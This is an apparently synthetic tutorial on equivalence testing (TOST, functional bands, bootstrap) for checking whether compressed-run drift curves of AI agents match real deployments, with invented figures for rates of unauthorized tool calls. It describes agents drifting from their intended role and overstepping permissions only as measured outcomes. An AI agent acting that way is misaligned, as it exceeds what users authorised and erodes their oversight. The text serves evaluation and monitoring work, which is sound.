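# Equivalence testing and tolerance margins for AI behavioral drift curves

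## What is a drift curve, and why does a non-significant difference not show that two curves match?

A drift curve plots a score for an AI agent's behavior, such as the percentage of its answers that break a rule, against time or amount of use. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks by calling software tools to search files, send messages, edit code or make purchases. A flat curve means the agent scores about the same in its third month as on its first day, while a rise or fall means its behavior has drifted. Behavior can drift even when nobody changes the agent's code or underlying model, because the agent stores memories and works from a growing record of its earlier exchanges.

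*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and agents, describes accumulated behavioral drift as an agent's movement, over repeated interactions, away from its intended role or from what the user currently wants. People expect an agent to keep behaving as it did before, which affects what they stop checking and how long they let it run unattended. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that drift in agents with long-term memory unfolds over hundreds or thousands of interactions and produces no detectable anomaly at any single step. Spot checks are therefore a poor safeguard, and detecting the drift takes a series of measurements.

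A deployment here is one agent installation that works for real users or on real tasks and has its own history and memory. A run is one operation of an agent in a laboratory, from start to finish. A compressed run fits the experience of a long deployment into a short time. For example, a laboratory might give an agent three months' worth of simulated requests in two days.

Developers compress testing mainly because they cannot wait six months to learn how each candidate version of an agent will behave after six months. Short tests can miss drift. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) recommends long simulations before release, because most of the models it tested did extremely well on static, single-turn benchmarks, yet many agents still drifted under pressure from their accumulated context. Privacy is another reason. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), which covers AI systems that give long-term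 mental health support, points out that chat logs reveal far more than users intend, but that nobody can evaluate the systems as real users experience them without such logs. Simulation can avoid this problem, though the same paper warns against drawing more from simulations than they can show.

Researchers need to show that a compressed curve matches the real one before anyone relies on it. The survey of security threats reports simulations by Lam and colleagues in which agents diverged markedly from their starting behavior after about 1,000 interactions. It advises treating that figure as an order of magnitude only, because the rate of divergence in the model depends on how varied the agent's experience is, and real inputs may vary much more or much less than simulated ones. A compressed run with bland, repetitive requests could therefore produce a flat curve for an agent that drifts badly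 in real use.

### The score shapes the curve

A drift curve is only as reliable as the score it plots, and two reasonable scores can give different curves for the same agent. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) plots a short-range curve from real use, covering 449 sessions with 80 participants. It divides each conversation into ten stretches and shows the share of the assistant's turns labeled "drift" in each. A language model assigned the labels. In a check on 12 of the sessions, human annotators marked 30 turns as drift. The model marked 15 of those turns and no others, so it missed half the drift that the annotators found.

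Twelve sessions are too few to estimate the miss rate precisely, but a labeler that misses drift could distort the curve. If it misses half of the drift at every stage, the curve keeps its shape at half the height. If it misses subtle early drift more often than blatant late drift, the curve comes out too steep. The effect on a comparison is worse, because a labeler that misses half of all drift in both compressed runs and deployments also halves the gap between their curves, making them look closer than they are.

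Some scores need no labeler. *SPASM* (2026), a framework for simulating people with stable personalities in dialogue, puts the same questions to the simulated person again and again, for example "What motivates you at this stage of your life?" Software turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the drift at turn t is the distance from the first answer:

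Drift(t) = 1 − cos(answer at turn t, answer at the start)

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, so an unchanged answer scores 0. The paper plots this score turn by turn and summarizes it as the area under the curve. The measure is easy to compute and repeatable, but it doesn't show the direction of change, so an answer that has become more careful can be as far from the baseline as one that has become reckless. The area also leaves out timing, so an agent that drifts early and returns to the baseline can have the same area as one that drifts only at the end.

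*ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark for long coding sessions, uses two scores. A judge model grades the agent's answers to probe questions, and a fixed rule checks whether the agent still follows a simple output format. When a second judge graded the probes, agreement was moderate (κ = 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), while the rank correlation was higher (ρ = 0.75). Judges with that pattern would often agree on which answers had drifted more but disagree on how much, which makes it harder to state the gap between two curves in points.

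User ratings can fail to reflect problems that appear in an agent's records. Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, audited Lita, a companion agent that they built and ran for about a month with nine colleagues. In a questionnaire at the end, the item "was consistent over time" averaged 72.2% of the scale range, and the item on remembering earlier conversations averaged 66.7%. However, the system logs showed that two of Lita's three memory layers had never carried out their accumulation step, because the code that compared new observations with old ones split text at spaces and the Japanese entries contained none. The logs also showed that the store of observations about users had discarded 73.6% of what it received. A single questionnaire with nine people can't establish a drift curve, but a laboratory that tracked Lita only by user ratings could have concluded that its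 memory worked well throughout the month.

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes combining 12 measures into an Agent Stability Index for systems in which several agents work together. The measures fall into four weighted groups: response consistency (0.30), tool use (0.25), coordination between agents (0.25) and behavioral boundaries (0.20). Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect stability. The first 20 interactions serve as the baseline. The index is calculated over rolling windows of 50 interactions, and a value below 0.75 for three windows in a row triggers an alarm.

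Rath's curves are projections from 847 simulated workflows that represent 3 to 18 months of use, with no deployment data. The index falls by 0.08 points per 50 interactions during the first 100 interactions, and by 0.19 points per 50 between interactions 300 and 400. This acceleration comes from the simulation model, and real agents may or may not show it. The index also makes some results hard to interpret. Human interventions rise from 0.31 per task in stable systems to 0.98 in drifted ones, but the intervention rate is one of the index's 12 components, so part of the rise follows from the definition.

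### What a significance test leaves open

Once a laboratory has chosen a score and has curves from both compressed runs and deployments, the usual next step is a significance test. The null hypothesis is that the two sources have the same true average. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

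A confidence interval gives the range of true differences compatible with the data. If a study were repeated many times, 95% of its 95% intervals would contain the true difference. Power is the probability that a test comes out significant when a difference of a stated size exists. *Replication of null results* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2024) explains that with 80% power, one study in five will miss the difference it was designed to detect, and that misses are more frequent with lower power.

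An imaginary pilot has three compressed runs and three deployments, each scored by the percentage of tool calls that the user had not authorized. The compressed runs average 0.4 percentage points more than the deployments, with a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error in that difference) of 0.3 points. The t-statistic is the difference divided by its standard error, or 1.33. Six curves minus two estimated averages leave 4 degrees of freedom, the amount of information available for estimating the noise. With so few, the p-value is about 0.25, so the difference is not significant.

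With 4 degrees of freedom, the 95% interval uses a multiplier of 2.78, so it extends 0.83 points to either side of 0.4, from about −0.43 to 1.23. The interval includes zero, but it also includes differences of more than a percentage point. If the real rate of unauthorized calls were 2%, an excess of 1.23 points would mean that the compressed runs overstated it by more than half. The test also has low power, since with this much noise a true difference of 0.8 points would reach significance only about half the time.

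Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, give two possible explanations for a non-significant result. Either there is no meaningful difference, or there is one and the study had too few subjects or too much variability to detect it reliably. In their example, heart rates in two small groups do not differ significantly (p = 0.28), but the data cannot rule out a gap of 3 beats per minute, the largest that the example treats as irrelevant. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, writes that p-value analysis can provide evidence against the null hypothesis but never for it.

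A smaller pilot lets larger differences pass as non-significant. With three curves on each side, any observed difference below 0.83 points passes. With two on each side and the same scatter, the limit rises to about 1.58 points, because the standard error grows and the multiplier rises to 4.30. With 20 on each side, the limit falls to about 0.24, and the observed difference of 0.4 would be significant. Treating non-significance as a match therefore rewards laboratories for collecting little data, while a large enough study will detect even a trivial difference and fail the match.

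The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, a large effort to repeat published experiments, counted a replication as a success when both it and the original study were non-significant. By that rule, 11 of 15 null results replicated. Pawel and colleagues reanalyzed the same 15 with an equivalence test, which checks whether the data exclude every difference larger than a stated margin. Even with a generous margin of 0.74 standard deviations, only 4 of the 15 pairs passed, so most of the supposed successes were inconclusive. Getting 11 pairs to pass would have required a margin above 2 standard deviations, which Pawel and colleagues call unrealistic.

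There is a reasonable case for giving null results some weight. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* notes that in the Neyman–Pearson framework, which treats a test as a rule for action with known long-run error rates, a researcher who fails to reject the null hypothesis in a sufficiently powered study may act as if it were true. But power always refers to a difference of a particular size, so a laboratory that claims enough power has to say which difference its study was powered to detect. That difference is very like a margin, and the laboratory could test against it directly. When power is low or unknown, the article recommends calling the data inconclusive and pointing to the important differences that the confidence interval still includes.

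*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) compared five ways of slowing drift in language models that play people with ADHD, and found that adaptive timing of the corrections did not outperform a fixed schedule. That finding alone does not show that the two work equally well. Equivalence tests avoid this problem by reversing the burden of proof, as Dette and Kokot put it in *Efficient tests for bio-equivalence in functional data* (2020). The null hypothesis is that the difference is too large, and researchers conclude that the two are equivalent only if the data reject it. Small, noisy studies therefore tend to fail the test, as they should.

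### The running example

All later calculations use the invented data below. The score is again the percentage of an agent's tool calls that are unauthorized, tracked over 12 weeks of use or, in the compressed runs, over simulated experience that represents 12 weeks. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) measures similar behavior, testing whether agents stay within their permissions over several tool calls, with 648 samples that include points where overstepping brings an immediate benefit. The invented figures for week 12 are as follows.

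| | Real deployments | Compressed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of curves | 16 | 20 |
| Average score | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Standard deviation between curves | 0.6 points | 0.2 points |

The compressed runs average 0.3 points more than the deployments. The standard error of that difference is √(0.6²/16 + 0.2²/20), or about 0.16 points. An ordinary test that allows for the unequal spreads gives a p-value of about 0.07 and a 95% interval from about −0.03 to 0.63 points. A laboratory that takes a non-significant difference to mean that the curves match would report a match here.

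An equivalence test at the 5% level uses the 90% interval, which runs from about 0.03 to 0.57 points. All of it lies above zero, so the compressed runs probably overstate the rate of unauthorized calls. At the upper end, the excess is about a quarter of the real average. Whether that is close enough depends on the margin, the largest difference the laboratory will accept as a match.

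## How do two one-sided tests show that two drift rates are equivalent?

The two one-sided tests procedure (TOST) compares a single number from each group of curves. For drift, the obvious choice is the drift rate, which is the slope of a straight line through the curve, in points per week or per month. TOST can also compare scores at a fixed date. If the compressed and real curves in the running example started from the same score and rose in straight lines, a gap of 0.3 points at week 12 would mean their drift rates differed by 0.025 points per week. Dividing the margin by 12 as well would give the same test result. Curves that bend need tests on the whole curve, because a single slope can hide the bend.

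TOST comes from drug regulation. A company that wants to sell a generic drug has to show that the drug delivers about as much of the active ingredient into the blood as the original does. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts this if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two averages lies between 80% and 125%. *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (Schuirmann, 1987) explained the reasoning behind the tests and compared them with the method then in common use. Schuirmann, who worked at the FDA, wrote that experts in medicine and biopharmaceutics, not the statistician, should set the margin.

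### Two null hypotheses, one interval

Write δ for the true difference between the two averages (compressed minus real), d for the observed difference and SE for its standard error. Equivalence means that δ lies between −Δ and +Δ. It can fail to do so in two ways, and each gets its own null hypothesis and t-statistic:

- δ ≤ −Δ (the compressed runs understate drift by at least the margin), with t₁ = (d + Δ) / SE
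- δ ≥ +Δ (the compressed runs overstate drift by at least the margin), with t₂ = (Δ − d) / SE

Both statistics have to reach a critical value t*. If the true difference were exactly at either margin, the statistic for that margin would exceed t* only 5% of the time.

In the running example, d is 0.3 and SE is 0.1565 before rounding. The data give about 18 degrees of freedom, for which t* is 1.74. With an illustrative margin of 0.6 points, t₁ = 0.9/0.1565 = 5.75 and t₂ = 0.3/0.1565 = 1.92. Both exceed t*, so both tests reject their null hypotheses and the laboratory can declare equivalence. With a margin of 0.5 points, t₂ falls to 1.28, which is below t*, so the laboratory cannot declare equivalence.

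The two tests are equivalent to a single check on a confidence interval. The condition t₁ ≥ t* is the same as d − t*·SE ≥ −Δ, and t₂ ≥ t* is the same as d + t*·SE ≤ Δ. Both tests therefore reject exactly when the interval from d − t*·SE to d + t*·SE fits between −Δ and +Δ. This is a 90% interval because it leaves out 5% at each end. In the running example its upper end is about 0.57 points, so the tests show equivalence exactly when the margin is at least that large.

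A 95% interval leaves out only 2.5% at each end, so using it means running each test at the 2.5% significance level. Here its upper end is 0.63, so the compressed runs would fail at a margin of 0.6. A laboratory may prefer this stricter test when a false match would have serious consequences, but it has to choose before it sees the data. The interval also has to leave out the same percentage at each end. An interval that left out 1% at one end and 9% at the other would still be a 90% interval, but one of the two tests would run at the 9% level.

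Researchers who run several tests usually use a stricter threshold for each, because every extra test adds another chance of a false positive. TOST needs no such correction for its two tests, because a verdict of equivalence requires both to reject. Suppose the compressed runs really overstate the score by 0.6 points or more. Then only the second null hypothesis is true, and its test will wrongly reject it at most 5% of the time. The first test will probably reject its own null hypothesis, correctly, but this cannot raise the error rate because equivalence still requires the second test to reject. The same argument holds for a true difference of −0.6 or below, and the two null hypotheses cannot both be true.

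With noisy data the error rate is far below 5%, because the interval may be too wide to fit inside the margin. The pilot with three compressed runs and three deployments had a standard error of 0.3 and 4 degrees of freedom, for which t* is 2.13, so its 90% interval extends 0.64 points to either side of the observed difference. At a margin of 0.6, the pilot could not have passed even if the two averages had been identical.

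The older method, which Schuirmann calls the power approach, accepted a non-significant difference as equivalence if the study's estimated power was at least 80%. Under this method, more precise data can turn a pass into a failure even when the observed difference stays the same. In Schuirmann's example, the margin is 20 units, the observed difference is 10, and there are 10 degrees of freedom. With a standard error of 6, the difference is not significant and the estimated power is high enough, so the method declares equivalence. With a standard error of 2, the difference is significant, so the method does not declare equivalence.

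TOST gives the reverse result. Only the precise study passes, because its t₂ of (20 − 10)/2 = 5 exceeds the critical value of 1.81, while the noisy study's t₂ of (20 − 10)/6 = 1.67 does not. The power approach also lacks a stable error rate. Its maximum chance of wrongly declaring equivalence is 6.0% with 10 degrees of freedom and 9.6% with 40, and it approaches 20% as studies grow.

### The possible verdicts

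*Demonstrating Comparability of Stability Profiles Using Statistical Equivalence Testing* (Sidor, Burdick and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes three TOST outcomes by where the interval lies: wholly inside the margin, wholly outside it, or across its edge. Considering whether the interval contains zero gives more combinations. The table uses invented intervals and a margin of 0.6 points, except for the second row, which is the running example.

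| 90% interval for the difference | Verdict |
|---|---|
| −0.20 to 0.40 | Equivalent, with no detectable difference |
| 0.03 to 0.57 | Equivalent, and statistically different |
| −0.30 to 0.90 | Inconclusive, with no detectable difference |
| 0.10 to 0.90 | Inconclusive about equivalence, but statistically different |
| 0.70 to 1.30 | Not equivalent |

The two findings in the second row are consistent because a difference can be real and still be small. The interval is a 90% interval, so "statistically different" here means significant at the 10% level, and the running example's p-value of 0.07 would miss the usual 5% level. With four times as many curves and the same averages and spreads, the interval would shrink to about 0.17 to 0.43. The difference would then be significant by any common standard, and the evidence for equivalence would also be stronger. The laboratory should report both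 findings, since anyone who uses the compressed runs will want to know that they give slightly high drift rates.

After an inconclusive result, the two drift rates may or may not be equivalent. Schuirmann notes that further studies of the same products could still establish equivalence, and Sidor and colleagues expect that enough additional data would settle the question either way. But a laboratory that keeps adding runs and retesting until the confidence interval fits within the tolerance margins will exceed the 5% error rate, unless it has planned for the repeated tests.

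Sidor and colleagues call the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence the consumer's risk, and the chance of missing a true equivalence the manufacturer's risk. TOST caps the consumer's risk at 5% whatever the sample size, so a small study raises the manufacturer's risk instead. In a drift comparison, the laboratory that wants to rely on compressed runs bears the manufacturer's risk, and the agent's users bear the consumer's risk.

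### When one side is enough

When a difference would be harmful in only one direction, a non-inferiority test keeps the one-sided test against that direction and drops the other. Wellek and Blettner, in *Establishing equivalence or non-inferiority in clinical trials*, recommend confidence intervals as the simplest way to show either equivalence or non-inferiority.

For example, a developer who replaces the model inside an agent wants to know whether the new version drifts faster than the old one, and would welcome slower drift. The developer therefore only has to rule out that the new drift rate exceeds the old by Δ or more. To do this, the developer checks that the upper end of the 90% interval is below Δ, regardless of where the lower end falls.

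A laboratory could treat compressed experiments the same way and rule out only understated drift, which is arguably the dangerous error. In the running example, the whole 90% interval lies above zero, so the data reject every understatement, however small, at the 5% level. However, compressed runs that overstated drift by 10 points could pass this test just as easily.

That might be tolerable for a single decision about whether to release an agent, since a test that exaggerates drift errs on the side of caution. It is much less tolerable when the laboratory uses compressed runs to choose between versions or to measure whether a fix works. If compression adds 10 points to one version's score and 2 to another's, the laboratory may pick the version that drifts more in real use. It may also abandon a good agent because of drift that only compression caused. Claiming that the compressed curve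 matches the real one means ruling out both overstated and understated drift, so it requires both tests.

### A worked example with degradation slopes

Sidor and colleagues apply TOST to slopes, so their example closely resembles a drift comparison. A drug maker changes its manufacturing process and wants to show that the new product loses purity at about the same rate as the old one. It stores four production batches of each at a temperature that speeds up degradation and measures their purity at 0, 2, 4 and 6 months. The margin is ±1% of purity per month.

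The old lots lose 1.13% per month on average and the new lots 1.56%. The variance of a single lot's slope is 0.0967, and there are four lots on each side, so:

- difference (old minus new) = −1.13 − (−1.56) = 0.43
- SE = √(0.0967 × (1/4 + 1/4)) = 0.220
- t₁ = (0.43 + 1) / 0.220 = 6.50
- t₂ = (1 − 0.43) / 0.220 = 2.59

The critical value with 22 degrees of freedom is 1.717, and both statistics exceed it. The 90% interval is 0.43 ± 1.717 × 0.220, or 0.05 to 0.81, which fits inside ±1, so the slopes are equivalent by this margin. The interval also excludes zero (p = 0.063 for the difference), so this is another case where two averages differ detectably at the 10% level and still pass the equivalence test.

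The 22 degrees of freedom come from 32 readings, four from each of eight lots, minus eight starting levels and two average slopes. But the maker wants to draw a conclusion about future lots and has data on only eight. Counting each lot's slope as one observation leaves 6 degrees of freedom and raises the critical value to 1.94. The interval widens to roughly 0.00 to 0.86, which still passes. The same choice arises in drift studies, where counting each run's slope as one observation is safer because scoring a run daily instead of weekly adds readings but no runs.

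The new process passes even though its average lot loses 1.56% per month, more than the 1.53% that the steepest old lot lost.

A fifth lot from the old process would have a one-in-five chance of being steeper than the first four, so the steepest of those four is not a limit. Part of the unease comes from treating it as one. If the two processes were identical and lot slopes followed a normal distribution, the average of four new lots would be steeper than all four old ones about 11% of the time. The new process probably does degrade faster, and the p-value of 0.063 is consistent with that. But TOST permits a real difference as long as it is smaller than the margin, so a faster rate alone is no objection to the pass.

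The margin is harder to defend. At 1% per month it is 88% of the old average slope, so a new process that lost 2.1% per month would count as equivalent to an old one that lost 1.13%. Over the six months of the study, the average old lot loses about 6.8 points of purity and the average new lot about 9.4, but the margin would allow the average new lot to lose almost 12.8. Sidor and colleagues say that a margin should draw on scientific knowledge, clinical experience and the variation among old lots, but they do not show how these led to 1%. With a margin of 0.8% per month, the same data would have been inconclusive. Whether a difference of up to 0.81% per month is acceptable depends on how much purity the drug can lose before it harms patients or stops working, which cannot be determined from the slopes alone.

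### Equivalence tests in recent AI research

AI researchers have begun to use TOST, so far mostly to compare models, languages or prompts. Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026), in *Response drift across frontier large language models*, had 47 people rate the answers of ten models to 62 questions. "Drift" in their paper means deviation from an expert's reference answer, not change over time. Eight of the models scored between 77.6% and 80.5% deviation, and an ordinary test found no significant difference among them (p = 0.24). Aledhari and colleagues also ran TOST on all 28 pairs of these models, and every pair passed at a margin of 5 points.

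They also planned checks at 3 and 7 points. At 3 points, 24 of the 28 pairs passed, and the failures involved the models furthest apart. Any pair that passes at 5 points must also pass at 7, because an interval that fits inside ±5 also fits inside ±7, so only a narrower margin could overturn a pass.

The result also depends on which t-test is used. Aledhari and colleagues report using Welch's test, which treats the two models' scores as unrelated samples. Their analysis of variance implies a standard error of about 1.4 points for the difference between two models. For the widest pair, 2.9 points apart, t₂ would then be about 1.5 and the p-value about 0.06, so the pair would narrowly fail at a margin of 5 points. But all the models answered the same questions, and their scores on individual questions correlate at about 0.90. A paired test, which compares two models question by question, would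 cut the standard error to about 0.4. All 28 pairs would then pass at 5 points and roughly 24 at 3, so the reported counts fit a paired test much better than Welch's test.

Aledhari and colleagues justify the 5-point margin by comparing it with the much larger gap of 30 to 48 points between these eight models and the two best ones. This comparison doesn't establish whether a user would notice a 5-point difference, and on professional knowledge questions the gap to the best models is only 19.2 points.

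Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *NOLLI*, used a margin of 10 points to compare models' accuracy on English and Korean versions of their logic puzzle benchmark. They chose this margin because they had tuned the puzzles until a reference model's accuracy fell within 10 points of a target for each difficulty level. On eight kinds of directly translated puzzle, with 2,400 items per language, the accuracy gaps between languages ranged from −2.7 to +5.0 points across 12 models, and all 12 passed.

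A separate paired analysis of three of the puzzle types found significant differences for four of the 12, which Choi and colleagues describe as "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent". Across all eight types, DeepSeek-V4-Flash has the largest gap, scoring 49.5% in English and 44.5% in Korean. The 90% interval for that gap runs from about 2.6 to 7.4 points, so the test shows equivalence with a 10-point margin but would be inconclusive with a 5-point margin. A fixed margin in points also allows a larger relative drop for weak models. Solar-100B solved 14.7% of the English puzzles, so its true score could be almost two-thirds lower in Korean and still fall within the 10-point margin. Choi and colleagues caution that equivalence within 10 points does not mean equal accuracy.

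They also corrected their p-values for testing 12 models. TOST needs no correction for the two tests within one comparison, but each additional model adds another chance of a false verdict. A laboratory that tests 12 behavioral scores for equivalence and reports whichever ones pass has the same problem.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested whether encouraging a model to reason longer helps it solve puzzles that require tracking a changing list exactly. With this encouragement, GPT-4o's accuracy on the harder puzzles rose from 28.3% to 29.1%. The p-value of 0.38 implies a 90% interval from about −1.3 to 2.9 points, well inside the 5-point margin, and the paper reports equivalence for this model and three others.

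Each of those tests uses only three runs per prompt. Guo and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls the randomness of their output, to 0, so the runs differed only because of small irregularities in the computing hardware and servers. They say that the runs are not independent samples and call the equivalence claim "suggestive". A test on the 5,000 individual puzzles would have been stronger, they explain, but they had not kept results that could be matched by puzzle across the two prompts. Compressed runs can have the same problem. Three repeats of one simulated history may agree closely and produce a narrow interval, but that interval does not account for how much the drift rate would change with a different history.

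## How is equivalence tested over a whole drift curve?

Two drift curves can start and end at the same values and have the same fitted slope, yet differ widely in between. Suppose one agent's rate of unauthorized tool calls rises from 1.0% to 1.9% in six weeks, then slows and reaches 2.2% in week 12. Another agent's rate rises from 1.0% to only 1.3% in six weeks, then accelerates to 2.2% in week 12. A straight line fitted to either agent's three scores rises by 0.1 percentage points per week. Tests on the slope and on the week 12 score would find no difference, although the curves are 0.6 percentage points apart at week 6.

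Both shapes appear in research on drift. Rath's simulated agents drift faster as use accumulates. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) measured how far several language models' predictions diverged from those of GPT-4.1 at each turn of a conversation, and found that the divergence settled around a stable level. Their conversations were short (eight turns in one of the two tasks), so we can't tell from them whether drift also levels off over weeks of use. If it does, a compressed run with steadily rising drift could match a deployment at week 12 but misrepresent most of the earlier weeks.

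Drug researchers have the same difficulty with summary numbers. Dette, Möllenhoff and colleagues (2018) point out in *Equivalence of regression curves* that two drugs can have similar peak concentrations and total exposure even though their concentrations change very differently over time. They recommend comparing the curves directly.

### The equivalence band

A whole-curve test needs a limit for every point on the time axis. Write δ(t) for the true difference between the average curves at time t (compressed minus real), κ_l(t) for the lower limit and κ_u(t) for the upper limit. Together the two limits form the equivalence band. The hypotheses are:

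- null hypothesis: at one or more times t, δ(t) is outside the band or on its edge
- alternative: κ_l(t) < δ(t) < κ_u(t) at every time t

If the margin is the same throughout, κ_l(t) = −Δ and κ_u(t) = +Δ. The null hypothesis is then that the maximum deviation, the largest value of |δ(t)|, is at least Δ.

The limits can also vary over time. In *Equivalence Testing for Functional Data*, Fogarty and Small (2014) compared a new light-based device for measuring lung volume with the standard spirometer. Doctors most need accurate readings around maximal volume, so the band narrowed to ±0.10 in the middle of each breath and widened to ±0.20 at the start and end. Fogarty and Small chose these limits for illustration and wrote that real ones must come from consultation with lung specialists.

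A drift band could likewise be narrower in the weeks when users tend to stop checking the agent, or narrower below zero than above it if understating drift is the more dangerous error. The laboratory has to draw the band before it sees the curves, because otherwise it could widen the band where its compressed runs fit badly.

A paper with "equivalence" in its title may not test these hypotheses. *Equivalence Test for Mean Functions from Multi-population Functional Data* (Xu, Wood and Yang, 2025) tests the null hypothesis that the average curves are identical. A laboratory that used this test and found no significant difference could not conclude from that result that the curves are equivalent.

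### A separate test at every time point

Fogarty and Small extend TOST to whole curves by running it at every time point and declaring the curves equivalent only if every test passes.

So far, the running example has scores only for week 12. Suppose those scores come from the invented curves below, in which the deployments level off and the compressed runs rise steadily. For simplicity, the spread between curves is the same every week, so each 90% interval is the difference plus or minus 0.27 points. The margin is still 0.6 points.

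| Week | Real deployments | Compressed runs | Difference | 90% interval | Inside ±0.6? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.70% | 1.25% | −0.45 | −0.72 to −0.18 | No |
| 4 | 2.00% | 1.50% | −0.50 | −0.77 to −0.23 | No |
| 6 | 2.10% | 1.75% | −0.35 | −0.62 to −0.08 | No |
| 8 | 2.20% | 2.00% | −0.20 | −0.47 to 0.07 | Yes |
| 10 | 2.20% | 2.25% | 0.05 | −0.22 to 0.32 | Yes |
| 12 | 2.20% | 2.50% | 0.30 | 0.03 to 0.57 | Yes |

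The compressed runs passed at week 12, but they fail over the whole curve. The failure is inconclusive, since the true gap may be below 0.6 points in every week. At week 12 the compressed runs seem to overstate drift slightly, but the table shows that they understate it in the first six weeks, which the week-12 test missed. A laboratory that relied on these runs would expect about 1.5% unauthorized calls after a month, when the real average was 2.0%.

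The choice of time points also matters. The same curves would have passed with scores from weeks 8, 10 and 12 only. Fogarty and Small warn that the grid of time points must be fine enough to include any region where the curves might differ.

The intervals in the table come from a formula. Fogarty and Small obtain theirs with a bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by drawing new samples from the data. For the running example, a computer would:

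1. draw 16 curves at random from the 16 deployments, and 20 from the 20 compressed runs, putting each curve back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all
2. average each group and subtract one average curve from the other
3. repeat this thousands of times and use the spread of the results at each week to form that week's 90% interval

Each draw takes whole curves, not individual weekly scores. An agent that scores high in week 4 will probably score high in week 6 too, and drawing whole curves preserves that correlation.

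#### Why six tests need no correction

The weekly tests need no correction because all of them have to pass. The same is true of the two tests within an ordinary TOST, which *Multiple testing* (2026) also leaves uncorrected. If the true gap at week 4 is 0.6 points or more, the week-4 test passes at most 5% of the time, and requiring the other five to pass can only lower the chance of a false verdict of equivalence.

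The same requirement makes the method conservative, meaning its real error rate is often far below 5% and it misses many true equivalences. If the true gap were exactly 0.6 points in all six weeks and the weekly errors were independent, all six tests would pass in fewer than one in ten million studies. With the running example's noise, two identical average curves would pass at a single week about 96% of the time, but at all six weeks only about 80% of the time if the weeks were independent. Real weekly scores are correlated, so the drop would be smaller.

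Fogarty and Small explain why, without further knowledge, each test should stay at 5% rather than be relaxed to recover this loss. They mention that with 20 independent time points, each test could run at a level of about 0.86, because 0.86 to the 20th power is about 0.05. That is safe only if the true gap is at the edge of the band at all 20 points. If the gap is at the edge at one point and close to zero elsewhere, as in the kind of example they use, the other 19 tests will almost always pass, and the chance of a false verdict will be about 86%. In their simulations, the error rate approached 5% as the result came to depend on a single time point.

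*Multivariate Adjustments for Average Equivalence Testing* (Boulaguiem, Insolia and colleagues, 2024) offers a sounder correction for studies with several outcomes, which could be weekly scores. Its algorithm finds the non-equivalent case most likely to pass by mistake, then raises the significance level until that case's chance of passing reaches the allowed error rate. The corrected test is always at least as likely as the ordinary one to detect a true equivalence. The paper also shows that the ordinary test cannot pass if even one outcome is too noisy, as the scores in the small pilot were.

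Some software is stricter than it needs to be. The R package fdars requires a confidence band for the entire difference curve to fit inside the margin. An example in its documentation compares groups of 30 and 25 curves simulated from the same process, with a margin of 0.5. The largest observed gap is 0.23, but the band reaches 0.5015, so the curves fail the equivalence test. Separate 90% intervals at each point would reach only about 0.37 and pass. With a different bootstrap setting, the band reaches 0.4998 and the curves pass, so a laboratory should fix such settings in advance.

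#### Equal averages, unequal spread

The lung data consisted of 453 pairs of breaths from 16 people, and both devices recorded each breath at 25 time points. The average curves passed the equivalence test. Fogarty and Small also tested whether the devices had similar variances, both from breath to breath and from person to person, but could not establish equivalence for either. They argue that similar averages are not enough to call two sets of curves equivalent.

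The running example would do much worse on spread. At week 12, the variance between compressed runs is only one-ninth of the variance between deployments, and the lung study's band required a ratio of at least about one-half. Even if the average curves matched, the compressed runs would give a poor idea of how badly an unusual deployment might drift.

### Testing the largest gap directly

Dette and Kokot developed a less conservative test for the same hypotheses. It estimates the maximum deviation and asks whether that one number is convincingly below the margin. With a constant margin, the steps are:

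1. Average the curves in each group, subtract, and find the largest absolute gap, D.
2. List the time points where the gap is nearly as large as D.
3. Draw whole curves with replacement, as before, and calculate the new difference between the averages. Subtract the observed difference, which leaves only the sampling error.
4. At the listed time points, find the largest error in the direction that would widen the gap.
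5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several hundred times, and take the value q that only 5% of the recorded errors fall below.
6. Declare equivalence if D < Δ + q.

If step 2 lists only one time point, q is about −1.645 standard errors, so the largest observed gap must be at least 1.645 standard errors below the margin. This is almost the same as the TOST requirement at that point. With two listed points and independent errors, q rises to about −0.76 standard errors, and the test becomes easier to pass. This is because, if the true gap equaled the margin at both points, chance would have to shrink both observed gaps at once to make the curves look equivalent.

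With five independent points, q is slightly positive, so the test could declare equivalence when the observed gap is just above the margin. This has a statistical justification, because the largest of several noisy gaps tends to overestimate the largest true gap. A safety reviewer might still find the verdict hard to accept, so a laboratory could also require D itself to be below Δ.

Dette and Kokot compared their test with Fogarty and Small's on simulated data. Each group had 100 curves, the equivalence limits were ±0.2, and each of the 1,000 repetitions used 300 bootstrap draws. They first gave the difference curve a short flat top and varied its height. When the true gap was above 0.2, both tests found equivalence less than 5% of the time, as they should. When it was below 0.2, Dette and Kokot's test detected equivalence substantially more often.

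They then fixed the largest gap at 0.194 and varied how long it lasted, from a single moment to 64% of the time axis. When the gap lasted only a moment, the two tests had similar power. In every other case the new test was substantially more powerful, and its advantage was clearer when the gap stayed near its maximum for longer. For drift curves, the new test would therefore help most when compressed runs score slightly too high or too low throughout, and only a little when they miss one brief episode.

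The running example would also fail this test. The largest gap is 0.50 points, at week 4. If that is the only week listed, D has to be below about 0.35 to pass. Adding week 2, where the gap is 0.45, would raise that limit to at most 0.48.

#### Two weaknesses with few curves

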